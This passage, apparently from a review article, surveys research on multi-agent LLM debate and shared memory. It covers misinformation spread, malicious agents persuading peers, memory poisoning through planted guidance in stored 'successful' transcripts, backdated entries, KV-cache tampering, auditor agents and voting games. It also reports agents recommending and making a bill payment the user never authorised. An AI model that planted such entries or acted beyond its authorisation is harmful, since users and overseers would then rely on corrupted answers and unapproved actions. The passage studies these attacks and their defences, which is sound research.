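They also proposed three remedies. The first keeps the most varied answers, so that repetitions don't pile up, and the second keeps the answers closest to the question. The third has a model list the errors in each answer and write a corrected version. Together, the remedies raised the accuracy of six GPT-3.5 agents from 74% to 79% on MMLU, an easier forerunner of MMLU-Pro, and from 63% to 69% on TruthfulQA. Some lowered accuracy when used alone. The second has the same weakness as a vector search,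 because an answer's closeness to the question doesn't show whether it is true.

### Using past debates to resist a wrong majority

Jin and colleagues argue that most remedies of this kind only weaken the influence of peers and don't correct the agent's own mistaken belief. Their system, R²-MAD, published in September 2026, uses a memory of past debates to address both problems. For each round of a past debate, an agent's memory bank stores the question, a summary of the discussion, all the agents' answers, the level of agreement, the correct answer and whether the agent ended up right.

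During a new debate, the system first collects the past cases most similar to the present situation. From these it picks a few, one at a time, always taking the case with the highest score:

λ × (similarity to the present debate) × (outcome) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest case already picked)

The outcome is 1 if the agent was right in the end and 0 if it was wrong. The weight λ equals 1 − γ × C, where C is the share of agents that hold the most common answer and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. Higher agreement lowers λ, so variety counts for more and past failures are more likely to be selected.

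In an invented example, γ is 0.8 and the system has already picked one case. Two candidates remain, a past success and a past failure, both with a similarity of 0.9 to the current debate. Their similarity to the case already picked is 0.8 for the success and 0.3 for the failure.

| Agreement among three agents | λ | Score of the success | Score of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All differ | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.08 |
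| Two agree | 0.47 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| All agree | 0.20 | −0.46 | −0.24 |

The failure comes first only when all three agents agree. The agents then see a warning that such a consensus has been wrong before. When they split two to one, the success still comes first, but by a smaller margin.

The system also uses the memory to label the other agents. It compares a peer's current answer with that peer's answers in the retrieved cases and calculates how often the peer was right, giving more weight to answers that are more similar to the current one. If the similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 and the peer was right only in the first case, its score is 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.40. A score below 0.45 gets the label "low confidence", a score above 0.55 gets "high confidence", and a score in between gets no label. The label is only text in the prompt, so the agent reading it may ignore it.

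Jin and colleagues ran three agents for three rounds on four benchmarks: difficult mathematics, MMLU-Pro economics, MMLU-Pro engineering, and TruthfulQA. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Vote | Plain debate | Masking | R²-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 50.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 44.8% | 50.5% |

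R²-MAD outperforms the best alternative by 0.9 to 2.1 points. The gains are larger on questions where most agents start out wrong, which the method was designed for. On economics questions of this kind, Qwen2.5-7B reached 29.4% with R²-MAD and 17.7% with plain debate. The wrong majority still prevailed in about seven out of ten of these debates with R²-MAD.

The labels seem to help more reliably than the retrieved cases. On the engineering questions with a wrong majority, the labels cut the rate at which correct agents switched to a wrong answer from 41.0% to 25.5%. On the economics questions, this rate rose slightly, from 14.8% to 15.7%, but wrong agents switched to the correct answer more than twice as often. Qwen3-8B agents averaged 78.2% accuracy when they saw the labels without the retrieved cases, slightly higher than when they saw both.

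R²-MAD depends on knowing which past debates ended correctly, which it determines from the benchmarks' answer keys. The researchers filled the memory in advance and left it unchanged during the tests. They warn that a memory of systematically mistaken debates could strengthen a wrong consensus, and they recommend auditing it before any serious use. If the agents' own majority decided which answers were correct instead, every unnoticed shared misconception would be stored as a success, and the peers who held it would then receive "high confidence" labels.

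Each agent in R²-MAD has its own memory bank, so the results don't show how the method would work with a shared store. Separate banks may protect agents less than they seem to, because they all record the same debates. A wrong outcome label for one debate could corrupt a case in every bank.

### One misinformed agent, or all of them

A false passage in the prompt is closer to a bad memory entry than a peer's mistake is. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such passages, each pointing to a wrong answer to one question about common sense, moral judgement or facts. They gave the passage to none, one, two or all of three agents as extra information, without telling them that it might be false.

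Reading a false passage on the subject lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Passages about something else, true or false, usually lowered it by at most 6 points. False text is therefore dangerous when it is relevant, and a memory search selects entries for their relevance.

Becker and colleagues ran the debates using only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading. These passages were stronger than average, so they probably caused larger losses than ordinary errors would. The researchers compared each debate with a vote among three independent answers, with the same number of agents having read the passage. They needed this comparison because two agents would outvote a single misinformed one even without debate, which could make debate look more robust than it is.

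With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On the moral questions it was worse, by 7 to 12 points when the debate also ended in a vote. This was because the misinformed agent persuaded some of its peers to abandon the right answer. With two or three misinformed agents, debate usually did better than the vote, by up to 24 points, or 29 when the last speaker's answer decided. But when all three had read the passage, debate ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not.

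These cases correspond to different memory designs. When each agent has its own bank, an error in one bank may reach only one agent, and the other two can outvote it. When agents with similar queries search one shared store, they are likely to retrieve the same false entry, which leaves no majority that hasn't seen it. Becker and colleagues didn't test a memory store, so the comparison is only an inference, but it suggests that sharing memory removes the protection that debate mostly relies on.

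In the same study, the misinformed agent had more chances to spread its false answer because it disagreed with peers in 50% to 93% of pairings, compared with 7% to 39% for an agent that hadn't read the passage. When they disagreed, peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer no more often than the other agent's. Peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

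Becker and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points when the agents voted. When the passage was true or absent, the warning made no statistically significant difference. A system could attach the same warning to every retrieved entry, but it often recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost when all three agents read the false passage.

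A verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. On the moral questions, accuracy fell by 7 or 8 points for two of the three models. Becker and colleagues attribute these results to the verifier speaking after the agents had already stated their solutions.

### Corrections that arrive late

Late correction can also do harm of its own. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, treats an agent's belief as a number and its error as the distance from the truth. In the simplest case, the agent keeps its belief from round to round except for a correction, which is a fraction β of the error as it stood δ rounds earlier:

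x(t+1) = x(t) − β × x(t − δ)

Suppose the error has been 1 for some time, β is 0.8 and the verifier takes two rounds. Over the next eight rounds, the error is 0.2, −0.6, −1.4, −1.56, −1.08, 0.04, 1.29 and 2.15. The verifier keeps correcting an error that has already gone, so the belief overshoots, and each swing is larger than the last. If a correction of the same strength were immediate, the error would shrink to a fifth of its size each round.

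For a delay of at least one round, the swings die out only if β is below 2 sin(π / (4δ + 2)). The limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.618 for two and 0.285 for five, so a slower verifier has to make smaller corrections. Itkin derives similar limits for networks of agents that also influence each other.

These results are exact for the equation, but it is much less clear whether language models follow it. In one experiment, agents estimated numbers while a program calculated the delayed correction and told them to apply it. For five of the six models, errors varied more with a five-round delay than with no delay. This shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction, but not that they would follow the equation without the program imposing it.

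It remains unclear whether delayed verification causes instability when agents answer factual questions. In the June 2026 version of the paper, titled *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, Itkin reported that answering from factual evidence removes the instability, because agents that reach the truth stay there. The September revision no longer supports this. It adds a study of 400 factual questions in which the verifier saw either the current answers or answers from five rounds earlier. The agents declined to answer so often that the study could not show whether the longer delay made errors more or less variable.

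The revision also explains why the original argument was too simple. A factual error can't fall below zero, so it can't overshoot in the same way, and without outside pressure it settles at zero. But a steady push towards the false answer can keep it from settling. In one of Itkin's examples, the error repeats the cycle 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever. A false entry that agents retrieve in every round could create such a push, and then correcting the agents without correcting the entry would not be enough.

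Stronger evidence for checking early comes from a simpler arrangement, in which agents work one after another and each builds on the previous agent's output. *The Hallucination Snowball* reports that a check between the stages left 16.2% of made-up statements in the final output, while the same check at the end left 58.4%, only 2.3 points better than no check. The equivalent in a shared memory is to check each entry before it is committed. Once an entry is in the store, other agents can retrieve it and propose new entries based on it, and deleting the original won't remove those.

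## What a malicious member can do through the memory

Unlike an honest agent that stores a false entry by mistake, a malicious agent can choose which question to target, which wrong answer to promote and when to act. It may belong to someone who wants that answer, or it may be an ordinary agent whose instructions an outsider has changed. How much harm it can do depends largely on its access to the memory.

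### Four degrees of access

A threat model defines what an attacker can and cannot do. The four below differ in the attacker's access, and the example in each is the false claim that Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.*

| What the attacker can do | What remains out of reach | How Hooper could get the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Speak in the debate | Later debates | The agent argues for Hooper until the others agree |
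| Have its contributions stored | The choice of what the system stores and retrieves | The agent mentions Hooper in a debate whose record the system keeps |
| Write entries directly | Existing entries and other agents' prompts | The agent adds an entry naming Hooper |
| Write entries and set their dates | Existing entries and other agents' prompts | The agent dates its entry later than the one naming Spielberg |

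In many systems, a malicious member can add content to the shared memory just by speaking, because the memory keeps what members say. Writing to the memory directly is harder. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls attacks that depend on direct access impractical, because the attacker would need the user's credentials. An agent's tools may also bring in corrupted material, which the agent then saves in the normal course of its work.

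The last row is the threat model in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*. The attacker knows the memory's vocabulary and dates its own entries, but it can't read other agents' state. It can still defeat a store that resolves conflicts by keeping the newest claim, because it can give its own claim the latest date. If the system dates the entries, the attacker has to write an entry after the honest one.

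### Persuasion within one debate

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, tested an attacker that could influence the other agents only through its messages. Three agents debated for three rounds and then voted, and one of them was assigned a wrong answer to defend throughout. The test used 100 questions each from MMLU, TruthfulQA, MedMCQA and a legal test. The adversary lowered the team's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%.

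A malicious member can cause part of this loss through its vote alone, without persuading the other agents. Suppose each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among three honest agents is then right 89.6% of the time. If one of the three is replaced by an agent that always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both honest agents are, which happens 64% of the time. The loss is smaller when the honest agents tend to make the same mistakes.

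The change between the first and last rounds is a better measure of persuasion, because the adversary votes in both. Over the rounds, teams of GPT-3.5 agents lost between 20.0 and 29.6 percentage points, depending on the test. Teams of GPT-4o agents were the most resistant, losing at most 6.0 points and gaining on two of the four tests.

Extending the debate to as many as nine rounds did not help, and agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger teams, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round. A warning about a possible adversary helped most, but not all, of the models.

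In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report nearly the same range, with a single persuasive agent lowering accuracy by 10% to 40% and raising agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. They also found that giving agents retrieved documents can strengthen the attack, even when the retrieval is poor, because the documents make flawed arguments look more credible.

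Newer models are much harder to mislead in this way. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three of five agents collude on the same wrong answer in 100 question-answering tasks. With GPT-4o, the team under attack got wrong 28.30% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack (15 of 53). The share was 6.90% with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra (2 of 61). Across all the settings they tried, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer gave it up.

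In Liu and colleagues' setup, the final answer came from an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the task, reads the responses and could compare the evidence behind them. In a majority vote, three colluding agents out of five would have won every time. When the researchers compromised the orchestrator itself, the attack succeeded on every question.

Their results also depend on how many agents see the false material. With false documents in the separate collections of three agents out of five, the attack succeeded 74% as often as it did against a single agent. A file that all five agents could read did more damage. In one office task, the user had authorised only a change of address, but the file led two agents to recommend paying a bill as well. After one round of debate, all five recommended it, and the orchestrator made the payment. A single agent with the same file changed only the address.

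According to *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025), models that reason at length before answering hold their first beliefs more firmly, and they persuade others far more easily when the others can read their reasoning. A memory that stores whole transcripts keeps that reasoning available to later readers.

### False guidance in the record of a success

In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) gave the malicious agent only the ordinary rights of a member. It could not write to the memory, edit it or influence the search. Three agents debated each question for two rounds, and the majority answer in the second round became the team's answer. Each trial began with an empty memory and consisted of ten questions followed by a target, the question the attacker wanted the team to get wrong.

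In the basic version, the system stored the full transcript of a debate only if the team's answer matched the answer key. Before each new debate, it gave every agent the three transcripts whose questions were most similar to the new question, and described those transcripts as verified successes.

The attacker knew the target question and the wrong answer it wanted, but not the right answer. In up to three of the ten earlier debates, it worked towards the correct result while adding false guidance about the target question. In the full attack, it also joined the target debate and urged the others to follow the stored guidance.

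An attack counts as successful if the team gives the attacker's chosen answer to a question it answered correctly without an attack. Success is therefore measured on 83, 83 and 67 of the 100 target questions in each of the three benchmarks for the basic memory, and on 81, 79 and 76 for G-Memory. All the agents ran on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model.

| Memory and condition | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
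|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: full attack | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Basic: stored guidance, attacker absent from the target debate | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Basic: same guidance given only in the target debate | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| G-Memory: full attack | 22.2% | 34.2% | 39.5% |
| G-Memory: stored guidance, attacker absent from the target debate | 9.9% | 13.9% | 18.4% |
| G-Memory: same guidance given only in the target debate | 2.5% | 25.3% | 10.5% |

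With the basic memory, the full attack lowered the team's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 83% to 16%. Each question in this version of the test has two options, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

With the basic memory, the attacker also didn't need to be present in the debate. The stored guidance alone misled the team several times as often as the same guidance spoken in the debate. An adversary modelled on the one in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues had success rates of 2.4%, 18.1% and 9.0%, no better than the spoken guidance, although Ahn and Chang did not try to optimise its arguments. With G-Memory, however, spoken guidance misled the team more often than stored guidance on TruthfulQA.

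### Storage, retrieval and influence

The attack succeeds only if the system stores a transcript that contains the guidance, the search returns that transcript for the target question, and the team gives the attacker's answer. Ahn and Chang measured each stage's success rate among the cases that had passed the one before, so the three rates multiply to the overall success rate. For MMLU-Pro with the basic memory, the overall rate is 0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380 = 0.325.

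| Memory and stage | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: storage | 98.8% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
| Basic: retrieval | 86.6% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| Basic: influence | 38.0% | 82.5% | 80.3% |
| G-Memory: storage | 95.1% | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| G-Memory: retrieval | 55.8% | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| G-Memory: influence | 41.9% | 67.5% | 71.4% |

Transcripts containing a malicious member's guidance are almost always stored, because guidance about a different question rarely stops the team from answering the current one correctly. Checking the team's answer against an answer key is about the strictest test of a debate's outcome that a system could apply, and it kept out almost none of these transcripts.

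G-Memory mainly reduces how often planted transcripts are retrieved. Ahn and Chang attribute this to its more selective handling of past debates. However, G-Memory gave the agents one past transcript and a few general lessons, while the basic memory gave them three transcripts, so a planted transcript had fewer chances to be retrieved. Testing the basic memory with a limit of one transcript would show how much of the drop comes from retrieving fewer transcripts.

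### Why a team's success lends credibility

A correct final answer doesn't verify the other claims in the transcript. Suppose a team is asked when *Poltergeist* came out and correctly answers 1982, but one message also falsely mentions that Hooper directed *E.T.* The other agents have no reason to dispute the remark, because the answer doesn't depend on it. The year matches the answer key, so the system stores the whole transcript as a success. In a later debate about *E.T.*, the agents find the remark in a record of verified team experience, although only the year was checked.

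In a live debate, the same claim is one agent's opinion, and the others can challenge it. Ahn and Chang argue that the attack works mostly because the claim comes from memory instead. They looked for this effect in the probabilities that honest agents assigned to each answer. Because these probabilities aren't available for gpt-5.4-nano, they used Gemma 4 31B, an openly available Google model, on 255 questions that it answered correctly without an attack.

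The honest agents gave the attacker's answer an average probability of 0.61 after reading the planted transcript, before the attacker had sent any messages. In the second round, the probability rose to 0.86 if the attacker was present to argue for the answer and was 0.59 if it was absent. When the attacker gave the same guidance without a stored transcript to support it, the probability was only 0.03.

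Timing and repetition may also be part of the explanation, along with credibility. The honest agents see guidance spoken in the debate only in the second round, after they have answered once. A stored transcript is in both agents' prompts from the start, and up to three transcripts may repeat the guidance. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned agent memories, reports that several poisoned entries can make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement or precedent. Ahn and Chang's comparison changes the timing, the number of copies and the label of success together. To isolate the label's effect, an experiment would need to show agents the same text in the same place without the label.

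### Questions that agents can work out for themselves

With the basic memory, retrieved guidance swayed the team in 38.0% of cases on MMLU-Pro, compared with more than 80% on TruthfulQA and MedMCQA. Ahn and Chang say this is because many MMLU-Pro questions need reasoning more than recall, so an agent can work out the answer again and notice that the guidance contradicts it. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA already sound plausible, and a MedMCQA question often depends on a medical fact that an agent cannot derive by reasoning.

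Gemma agents did not show this resistance. With the basic memory, the full attack succeeded on 87.8% of MMLU-Pro questions, 92.6% of TruthfulQA questions and 89.9% of MedMCQA questions. When the attacker only spoke the guidance, however, it worked at most 7.6% of the time. A model's resistance to persuasion in debate therefore does not reliably predict how it will treat its memory.

An agent can work out the right answer and still give a wrong one if it trusts the shared memory over its own result. In one MMLU-Pro case, an honest gpt-5.4-nano agent correctly calculated a net price of $4,210.78 but answered $4,738.42 because the stored guidance appeared to apply. When the attacker gave the higher figure in debate without the stored transcript, an honest agent attributed it to an arithmetic error.

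The amount of reasoning may also matter. Ahn and Chang ran Gemma with thinking mode off and gpt-5.4-nano at low reasoning effort. They didn't test whether more reasoning would have helped either model.

### An auditor that reads the transcripts

Ahn and Chang also tested an auditing agent, which took no part in the debates. It ran on gpt-5.4-mini, a somewhat larger model, with high reasoning effort. For each trial, it separately read the transcripts of the target debate and the three debates the attacker had selected for planting. It gave each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 100 without knowing whether the attack had worked, and a score above 50 counted as a flag. Ahn and Chang instructed it not to treat ordinary disagreement or a change of opinion as suspicious.

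| Memory and benchmark | Attack success without auditor | Attack success with auditor | Trials with a flag on a planting debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, MMLU-Pro | 32.5% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Basic, TruthfulQA | 79.5% | 45.8% | 33.7% |
| Basic, MedMCQA | 79.1% | 67.2% | 3.0% |
| G-Memory, MMLU-Pro | 22.2% | 7.4% | 30.9% |
| G-Memory, TruthfulQA | 34.2% | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| G-Memory, MedMCQA | 39.5% | 27.6% | 17.1% |

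The auditor did best where the false guidance conflicted with reasoning it could follow, and worst on medical facts it could not check from the transcript.

The column for attack success with the auditor overstates the auditor's protection, because it counts an attack as stopped if the auditor flagged any of the four transcripts. The auditor reviewed the debates afterwards and did not change the memory or the answers. A flag on the target debate could warn a user about a suspicious answer, but by then the planted transcript has already affected the debate. To keep the transcript out of the memory, the auditor has to flag a planting debate, and with the basic memory it did so in only 3.0% of the MedMCQA trials.

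Ahn and Chang do not report a false-alarm rate for honest debates, so readers cannot tell how many useful records a system would lose by discarding everything the auditor flagged.

### How far these results carry

The attacker in these trials had advantages that a real one might lack. It knew the sequence of questions in advance, including the target, which is unlikely where tasks arrive unpredictably. The memory also covered only ten earlier questions, so picking three at random would include at least one of the three most similar to the target 70.8% of the time. With 1,000 earlier questions, the figure falls to 0.9%. An attacker that chooses related questions will do better than chance, but only if related questions come up.

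The samples are small too, with 100 targets per benchmark and one run of each condition. For 83 questions, the margin of error on a success rate is up to about 11 percentage points either way. The gap between 79.5% and 18.1% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 32.5% and 22.9% on MMLU-Pro might be. All the questions were multiple-choice, the main model was small, and Gemma was the only model tested from another family. On the other hand, Ahn and Chang did not refine their fixed form of guidance through repeated trials, so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

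Correct entries already in memory can weaken an attack considerably if they concern the same subject. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied a single agent that answered questions about hospital patients and shared one memory among all its users. The attacker was an ordinary user who tried to make the agent return another patient's data. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six correct records already stored, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

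The protection worked at different stages for the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the correct records mostly kept the false one out of the search results. With Llama, the false record still appeared in the results in nearly every trial, but the agent followed the correct examples. Sunil and colleagues used only one pair of patients, and both models are old and small, so the exact rates may not generalise.

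Larger models don't seem to be safe from poisoned memory either. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases in which false material entered an agent's memory through a user's message, a tool or another agent. Without a defence, an average of 62.55% of the later answers matched what the attacker wanted, and 66.87% of GPT-5's did. Material from tools and other agents had more effect than material from users, and other agents are the usual source in a shared memory.

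Gao and colleagues also varied how visible the harm was when the material entered the memory. Single entries that were openly harmful succeeded in 45.37% of cases. Sets of entries that were harmful only in combination succeeded in 51.73%, and entries that had no effect until a particular situation arose succeeded in 76.72%. The guidance in Ahn and Chang's experiment belongs to this last type, because it concerns a question the team has not yet seen. Memories that kept text intact were the most vulnerable, and those that split it into separate facts were somewhat more robust.

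*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested even newer models. Once an assistant had retrieved a poisoned memory during a related task, the memory affected its behaviour in 60% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% with Gemini 3.1. When the user's request was only distantly related, the whole attack, including retrieval, succeeded in at most 5% of cases.

These tests used agents working alone. Their rates aren't directly comparable with the 6.90% for GPT-5 in debate, because the tasks and counting methods differ. The results do suggest that better models have become harder to argue into a wrong answer, but that their resistance to being misled by what they retrieve hasn't improved as much.

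### Memory that readers cannot inspect

Some systems pass on a model's internal state instead of text. As a model reads, it computes lists of numbers for each token and keeps them in a KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), from which another copy of the model can continue. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, divided the evidence for each question among several agents, which sent their caches and a short visible message to a coordinator. On 65 questions, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model got 33.8% exactly right with shared caches and 23.1% with text. But replacing part of one agent's cache with random values, or multiplying it by eight, reduced accuracy to almost zero, even though the visible message could still look plausible. A filter for caches of unusual size caught these crude changes but missed subtler ones that cut accuracy from 32.3% to 7.7%. An authentication code,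 which the sender computes from its identity, message and cache with a secret key, worked better. It accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. However, it detects only changes made after the sender has computed the code, so a malicious agent can still authenticate a harmful cache of its own.

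## Why a vote among the agents may not protect the memory

An authentication code can show which agent sent an entry, but not whether the system should store it. One way to decide is to have the auditors vote. Meng and colleagues argue that no voting rule can guarantee the memory's integrity, because agents may have reasons to vote badly. Part of their argument holds for any team, but other parts only for large teams or for votes with more than two options.

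### The memory update as a game

In mathematics, a game consists of participants, the choices each can make, and the payoff each receives for every combination of choices. In this game, the contributor chooses which update to propose, and each auditor chooses whether to check it and how to vote.

Meng and colleagues call the game zero-trust because its rules don't assume that any agent is honest. The contributor may want to promote a false conclusion, and an auditor may be helping the contributor or trying to keep true entries out. Most of the agents may be honest, but the designer can't rely on any particular one.

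The contributor's payoff for proposing an update Δ to a memory M is:

u_c = Pr(commit) × I(Δ, M) − D(Δ, M)

Pr(commit) is the probability that the update passes the vote. I is its influence on later searches and reasoning. D is its detectability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily others could recognise the update as inconsistent with the memory.

The payoff of auditor i is:

u_i = Align(Δ, M) − c_i × s_i

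Align ranges from −1 if the update contradicts the memory to +1 if the update supports or extends it. c_i is the amount of resources needed to check the update, such as tokens, and s_i is 1 if the auditor checks the update and 0 if it doesn't.

The contributor's best choice depends on the auditors. In an invented example, careful auditors approve 40% of false claims and 95% of true ones, while careless auditors approve everything.

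| Proposed entry | Influence | Detectability | Payoff with careful auditors | Payoff with careless auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about a famous film | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.02 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.50 |
| True claim about an obscure film | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.235 | 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 |

A contributor that maximizes only its payoff proposes the true claim to careful auditors and the false one to careless auditors. The example favors voting because it subtracts a penalty for detectability in both cases. In a real vote, a contributor faces no such penalty unless the designer adds a way to detect false entries and act on them.

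The participants are in equilibrium when none of them can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. A game like this always has at least one equilibrium, but it can be bad for the memory.

### Three bad equilibria

Meng and colleagues describe three equilibria that damage the memory. Each can do so in two ways, depending on what the contributor proposes.

| Equilibrium | Why the auditors vote this way | What happens to the memory |
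|---|---|---|
| Approval without checking | Checking costs effort, and one vote rarely matters | It becomes corrupted if the contributor is confidently wrong, or stays nearly empty if the contributor offers nothing definite |
| Collusion | A majority gets some side benefit from approving | It becomes corrupted, or loses useful facts if the majority backs a contributor that wants to suppress them |
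| Blanket rejection | A majority loses out when the contributor gains influence | It loses useful facts, or stays nearly empty if the other agents propose little |

One example from Meng and colleagues resembles approval without checking. A long conversation records that Alice moved to Boston in March and started a job at a tech company in April. An agent proposes, with great confidence, that she works in San Francisco, because many tech companies are based there. One auditor has already retrieved the entry about Boston but doesn't object, and the others have no reason to. Meng and colleagues conclude that the San Francisco entry would have passed a vote unanimously.

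That conclusion is a prediction. The experiments did not test a vote among the auditors as a safeguard, so they did not measure how often such a vote lets false entries through.

### When checking is worth the cost

In the auditor's payoff formula, alignment is the same whether or not the auditor checks. Checking therefore only lowers the payoff, so no auditor would do it, whatever the size of the team. In their proof, Meng and colleagues more reasonably assume that an auditor benefits from checking if its vote decides the outcome.

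With five auditors and a majority rule, one auditor's vote decides the outcome when the other four split two to two. If each of the four approves half the time, independently of the others, this happens with probability 6 × (1/2)⁴ = 37.5%. The table gives the probability for other cases.

| Number of auditors | Others approve 50% of the time | Others approve 70% | Others approve 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
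| 5 | 37.5% | 26.5% | 4.9% |
| 21 | 17.6% | 3.1% | under 0.001% |
| 101 | 8.0% | 0.001% | practically 0% |

The proof shows that the benefit of checking is at most twice this probability. With five auditors, if each of the other four approves half the time, the limit is 0.75, so an auditor could gain from checking if it takes little effort.

The figure is lower in a less extreme example, where half of all updates have an alignment of −1, an auditor that checks updates rejects exactly those, and an update affects the auditor's payoff only if the system commits it. In 37.5% × 50% = 18.75% of cases, checking then prevents a loss of 1, so it is worthwhile if the effort of checking lowers the payoff by less than 0.1875.

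Meng and colleagues claim that approving without checking is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the rest of the team does. The example shows that this is false for a small team when checking takes little effort. Their main experiments used six agents, which leaves five auditors. The result is much stronger for very large groups, because any one auditor's chance of casting the deciding vote approaches zero.

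A weaker version of the claim holds for five auditors. If four of them approve everything, the fifth can't change the outcome and has no reason to check. Universal approval is therefore an equilibrium even in a small team, and a team that reaches it may stay there.

Language models may not weigh costs in this way. An auditor doesn't pay for its own tokens, and a designer can instruct it to check. Models also tend to agree with confident peers, so auditors might approve a false entry even if the payoffs favored checking.

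### Colluders, blockers and the approval threshold

A colluding majority can pass any update under majority rule because it has enough votes. Meng and colleagues add that the colluders have no reason to defect as long as each gets any benefit from approving the update.

This is correct if the coalition is larger than it needs to be, because no single defector can then stop the update. In a bare majority, one defector can block the update, but the proof still includes the update's alignment in that defector's payoff. If committing a harmful update lowers each auditor's payoff by 1, a member of a bare majority gains from colluding only if its side benefit is greater than 1.

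Smaller coalitions are dangerous too, because honest auditors make mistakes. Suppose each honest auditor wrongly approves a false entry 30% of the time, independently of the others, and three approvals out of five are enough to accept it.

| Colluding auditors among the five | Chance that the false entry passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% |
| 1 | 34.8% |
| 2 | 65.7% |
| 3 | 100% |

A contributor may not need colluders if it can reword a rejected entry and submit it again. If the auditors judge each version afresh, ten attempts give it an 83% chance of getting one accepted. A voting system therefore needs to limit repeated proposals.

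Raising the approval threshold makes collusion harder but blocking easier. If an entry needs k approvals from five auditors, k colluders can force it through and 6 − k can block it. Under majority rule, both numbers are three. With a threshold of four, two auditors can keep any fact out of the memory, and if approval must be unanimous, one can.

### Strategic voting with two options and with three

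Meng and colleagues also appeal to social choice theory, the study of how groups make collective decisions. They argue that every commit rule is open to strategic manipulation because, they write, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that no mechanism can be strategy-proof, efficient and non-dictatorial at the same time. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences.

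Arrow proved something else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, his theorem is about combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No method can do this for every possible set of individual rankings while meeting all of these conditions:

- The collective ranking is complete and free of cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
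- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person always determines the result.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers voters who misreport their preferences, which none of the conditions does. Meng and colleagues cite Gibbard's and Satterthwaite's papers in the same passage. Under the theorem, a voting rule is either a dictatorship or open to strategic voting if it accepts every possible set of preferences, always chooses a single winner and allows at least three different options to win.

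A commit vote has only two options, to admit the update or reject it, so this theorem doesn't apply either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that majority voting satisfies the theorem's other conditions, including strategy-proofness, when there are only two options. An auditor whose goal is to get an entry into the memory can do no better than vote for it.

When auditors choose between two rival entries, they may have a third option, which is to store nothing. Suppose two auditors want the memory to name Spielberg as the director of *E.T.*, two want Hooper, and the fifth would rather store nothing but prefers Spielberg to Hooper. The option with the most votes wins. In a tie, the entry proposed first wins, which here is Hooper. If the fifth auditor votes to store nothing, Hooper wins the tie. If it misreports its first choice by voting for Spielberg, Spielberg wins. This strategic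 vote improves the memory, so a rule that permits strategic voting isn't necessarily harmful.

Strategy-proofness also offers less protection than its name suggests. It gives agents no reason to misreport their preferences, but an agent may prefer a false entry. A colluder that aims to put Hooper in the memory reports its true preference when it votes for Hooper, so strategy-proofness does not deter it.

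Auditors that share the goal of a correct memory may still have a reason to vote against their own judgement. Suppose five auditors each judge entries correctly 70% of the time, independently, half of all proposed entries are true, and an entry is accepted only if all five approve it. If one auditor judges an entry false, its vote matters only when the other four approve. If those four vote as they judge, their approval is strong evidence that the entry is true, and the odds in its favour are (7/3)⁴ × (3/7), or about 12.7 to 1. The auditor should therefore approve the entry, and if every auditor reasons this way, they will approve every entry regardless of what their checks find.

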